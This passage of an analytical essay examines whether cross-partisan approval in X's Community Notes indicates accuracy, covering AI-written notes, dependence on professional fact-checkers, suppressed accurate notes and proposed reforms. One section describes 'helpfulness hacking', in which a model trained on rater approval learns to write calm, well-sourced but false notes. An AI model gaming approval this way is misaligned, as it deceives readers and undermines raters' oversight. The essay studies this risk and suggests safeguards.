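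Miller and colleagues, a team at X, still cited this study in 2026 as evidence that Community Notes is accurate. They report how often X displays the notes from their AI system, but not how often those notes are true. Although AI now writes about half of all displayed notes, no one appears to have published an expert audit of the AI-written ones.

*Fact-check?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that cross-group approval is a sign of accuracy. It examined posts that users had asked to have verified and found that, in every topic, inaccurate posts received displayed notes more often than accurate ones did, as one would expect if approval tracks accuracy. But this only tests whether notes go to the right posts, and a note on a false post can also be false.

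Li and Bakker found that, among people who rated a note somewhat helpful or worse, 24.0% tagged AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% tagged human notes on the same posts as incorrect, which isn't a significant difference. Fewer people rated the AI notes unhelpful, so the share of all raters who considered them incorrect was probably lower. The AI notes also cited somewhat better sources. On an expert-based scale from 0 to 1, the websites they linked to averaged 0.79, compared with 0.75 for human notes, though the scale covered only 60% of the AI notes' links and 42% of the human notes' links.

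Raters catch some obvious errors. CJR describes two AI notes that raters kept from appearing, one that placed a September 2025 incident after the end of Donald Trump's presidency and another that called him a private citizen. Raters also reject accurate notes for sensible reasons. R Street found that AI notes rated Not Helpful were often true but beside the point, such as one that correctly said a public figure was at a security conference in Germany when the post was about what people had discussed there.

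R Street measures the quality of notes by whether raters found them helpful. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful. These figures measure approval, so they can't be used to test whether approval indicates accuracy.

### Help from professional fact-checkers

Some of the accuracy of Community Notes comes from professional fact-checkers outside the system. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) calls programs like it hybrids, because volunteers often rely on professional fact-checks to write notes. Miller and colleagues cite research by Zhao and Naaman, who found that community notes on common misinformation topics tend to build on professional work.

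AI note writers seem to depend on professional news and fact-checking at least as much as human writers do. R Street lists Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, AP News, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the sources AI writers cite most. In Li and Bakker's study, 3.9% of AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes.

This reliance on fact-checkers makes the notes more accurate when the fact-checkers are right, but it weakens the argument from independent errors. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning rater both approve a note because they read the same linked article, an error in that article would mislead both. The reliance also means that platforms can't safely replace professional fact-checking with bridging. If Meta's withdrawal from fact-checking in the United States leads to fewer published checks, volunteers and AI writers there will have less to cite.

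AI adds another shared source of error, because a flaw in a widely used system can recur in thousands of notes, far more than one person's research mistake would affect. Indicator warned that the leading bots' choice of topics and languages reflected bias in how they were set up. Raters may still catch such flaws, but they will often have no human-written note to compare with the AI's.

### Accurate notes that never appear

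Requiring approval from both sides also hides some accurate notes. In the example with unrelated mistakes, 36 of the 100 accurate notes failed. Many more fail when the truth embarrasses one side. If one side approves 95% of such notes and the other approves 20%, 81 of every 100 fail.

The most cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports the group's finding that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never reached users. The figure depends on which notes the group selected and how it judged their accuracy. It implies that X displayed 26% of the accurate notes, compared with 6.9% of all notes about that election in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data. The samples aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that accuracy helps a note get displayed even on a divisive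 subject.

R Street's display rates by topic also suggest that human notes have a harder time on political subjects.

| Topic | Human notes displayed | AI notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| Politics | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| War and conflict | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| Explicit misinformation | 8.6% | 19.9% |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 11.2% | 22.2% |

R Street takes the higher rates for AI notes as a sign that better-written notes can overcome political division. That may be partly right, though AI writers also benefit from working only on flagged posts.

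Not every hidden note is a suppressed truth. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), about 69% of notes were on posts where the note writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading, so some of those notes must have been wrong. Many other notes argue that a post doesn't need a note, and their writers intend them for fellow volunteers.

Even one-sided support is hard to interpret. R Street's figures imply that X's filter for polarized ratings stopped about 15,500 of the roughly 22,500 AI notes without a verdict, but R Street adds that in some cases the other side simply hadn't rated the note. Chuai and colleagues recalculated scores without the raters whose past ratings had conflicted with the note writer's. They found that these raters had lowered the scores of notes that later disappeared, but this doesn't show whether the notes were good.

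A simulation can avoid this problem because researchers decide in advance which notes are good. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), X's algorithm left only 1.3% of helpful notes unpublished when all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes. In a larger and more realistic simulation, it left more than 80% unpublished when raters varied widely in how readily they called notes helpful. Accurate notes can evidently fail for reasons unrelated to politics. These simulations can't show how well real raters recognize good notes, because their designers had to assume that they do.

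Some accurate notes never get written. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after X began scoring raters on how well they matched final verdicts, the share of newly annotated posts that were on controversial topics fell by 3.4 percentage points. The drop was especially large among people in the smaller political group. The cause is uncertain because the national launch happened around the same time.

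X would rather miss a good note than show a bad one. That is reasonable for a label seen by millions, but it means that the absence of a note is very weak evidence that a post is true. In *Fact-check?*, technology had the best coverage of any topic, and only 5.1% of technology posts had a displayed note.

### When a model learns to win approval

All the evidence so far concerns notes whose writers had aims besides approval, or whose training X hasn't fully disclosed. A model trained to raise its score will do whatever raises it, whether or not that makes the note more accurate. Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking" and expect that a model could learn to write notes that sound neutral and persuasive but aren't true. As models improve, they could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

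The earlier example shows how approval can rise while becoming weaker evidence of accuracy. Suppose training makes every note clearer and more persuasive, so that each side now approves 90% of accurate notes instead of 80%, and 60% of inaccurate ones instead of 30%. Both sides then approve 81 accurate notes instead of 64, and 36 inaccurate ones instead of 9. The average score rises, but the share of approved notes that are accurate drops from 88% to 69%.

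Bridging works against claims that appeal to one side's prejudices, but it offers little protection against a misleading note with a calm tone and an impressive list of links. Both sides find the tone and links appealing, so they make the same mistake. Nobody can tell this from the ratings, because an approval from someone the note has misled looks the same as any other.

Several of the automatic judges that X uses could reinforce this. For example, ClaimOpinion predicts raters' reactions rather than accuracy, so a false note in neutral language could score well. Chatbot answers could also create a false equivalence, even when each sentence is accurate.

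No published study shows that training on a bridging score has made a model less accurate. Li and Bakker's results give only a hint about the effects of such training, because they didn't train their AI writer on ratings. Raters approved of its notes more than human notes, and the gap was largest on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where authoritative sources are plentiful. The gap was minimal on posts about AI-generated content, which are harder to check. This pattern gives some reassurance that raters respond to evidence as well as tone.

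### Checking claims separately from approval

Li and colleagues propose, but did not test, giving raters AI assistance. One model would argue against a note, looking for misrepresented sources and contrary evidence, and another would defend it. The rater would then judge between them. This should make hidden errors easier to find, but the assistants could make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the note.

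X already checks some sources automatically. For posts with images or video, a model compares the post with screenshots of the pages that the note cites. If the note claims that a video is out of context, the cited page has to contain the same video. This is a better safeguard than another prediction of what raters will like, because it compares the note with evidence. Miller and colleagues report how many drafts pass all the filters, but not how many of the discarded drafts were wrong or how many errors remain.

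In Collaborative Notes, an AI revises its draft after feedback. Each draft must pass an AI estimate of accuracy, and the system can try up to ten times. If all ten drafts were inaccurate and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 65%. Real attempts won't be fully independent, and later drafts may be better, but repeated attempts make any imperfect check easier to pass.

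The feedback itself looks more promising. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes. The AI was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about whether a post deserved a note. Across 285 revisions, notes' scores improved most after suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. Raters apparently reward corrections, though the study measured approval and did not test accuracy separately.

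Goyal and colleagues propose instead giving more weight to better raters. Their model multiplies a note's quality by a number for each rater, ρ, that reflects how closely the person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after adjusting for leniency and ideology. On ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the model needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on widely rated notes. "Accuracy" here means how close the estimate is to the score a note would get with many more ratings.

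That could bring accurate notes to readers sooner, but it can't correct a shared misconception. The estimated quality comes from the raters, so if both sides believe something false, the raters who share the belief will look like the best judges. Checking against outside experts would avoid this. But as Goyal and colleagues observe, it is hard to label notes true or false without criticism from one or both political camps, and platforms turned to bridging partly because many people didn't trust the experts.
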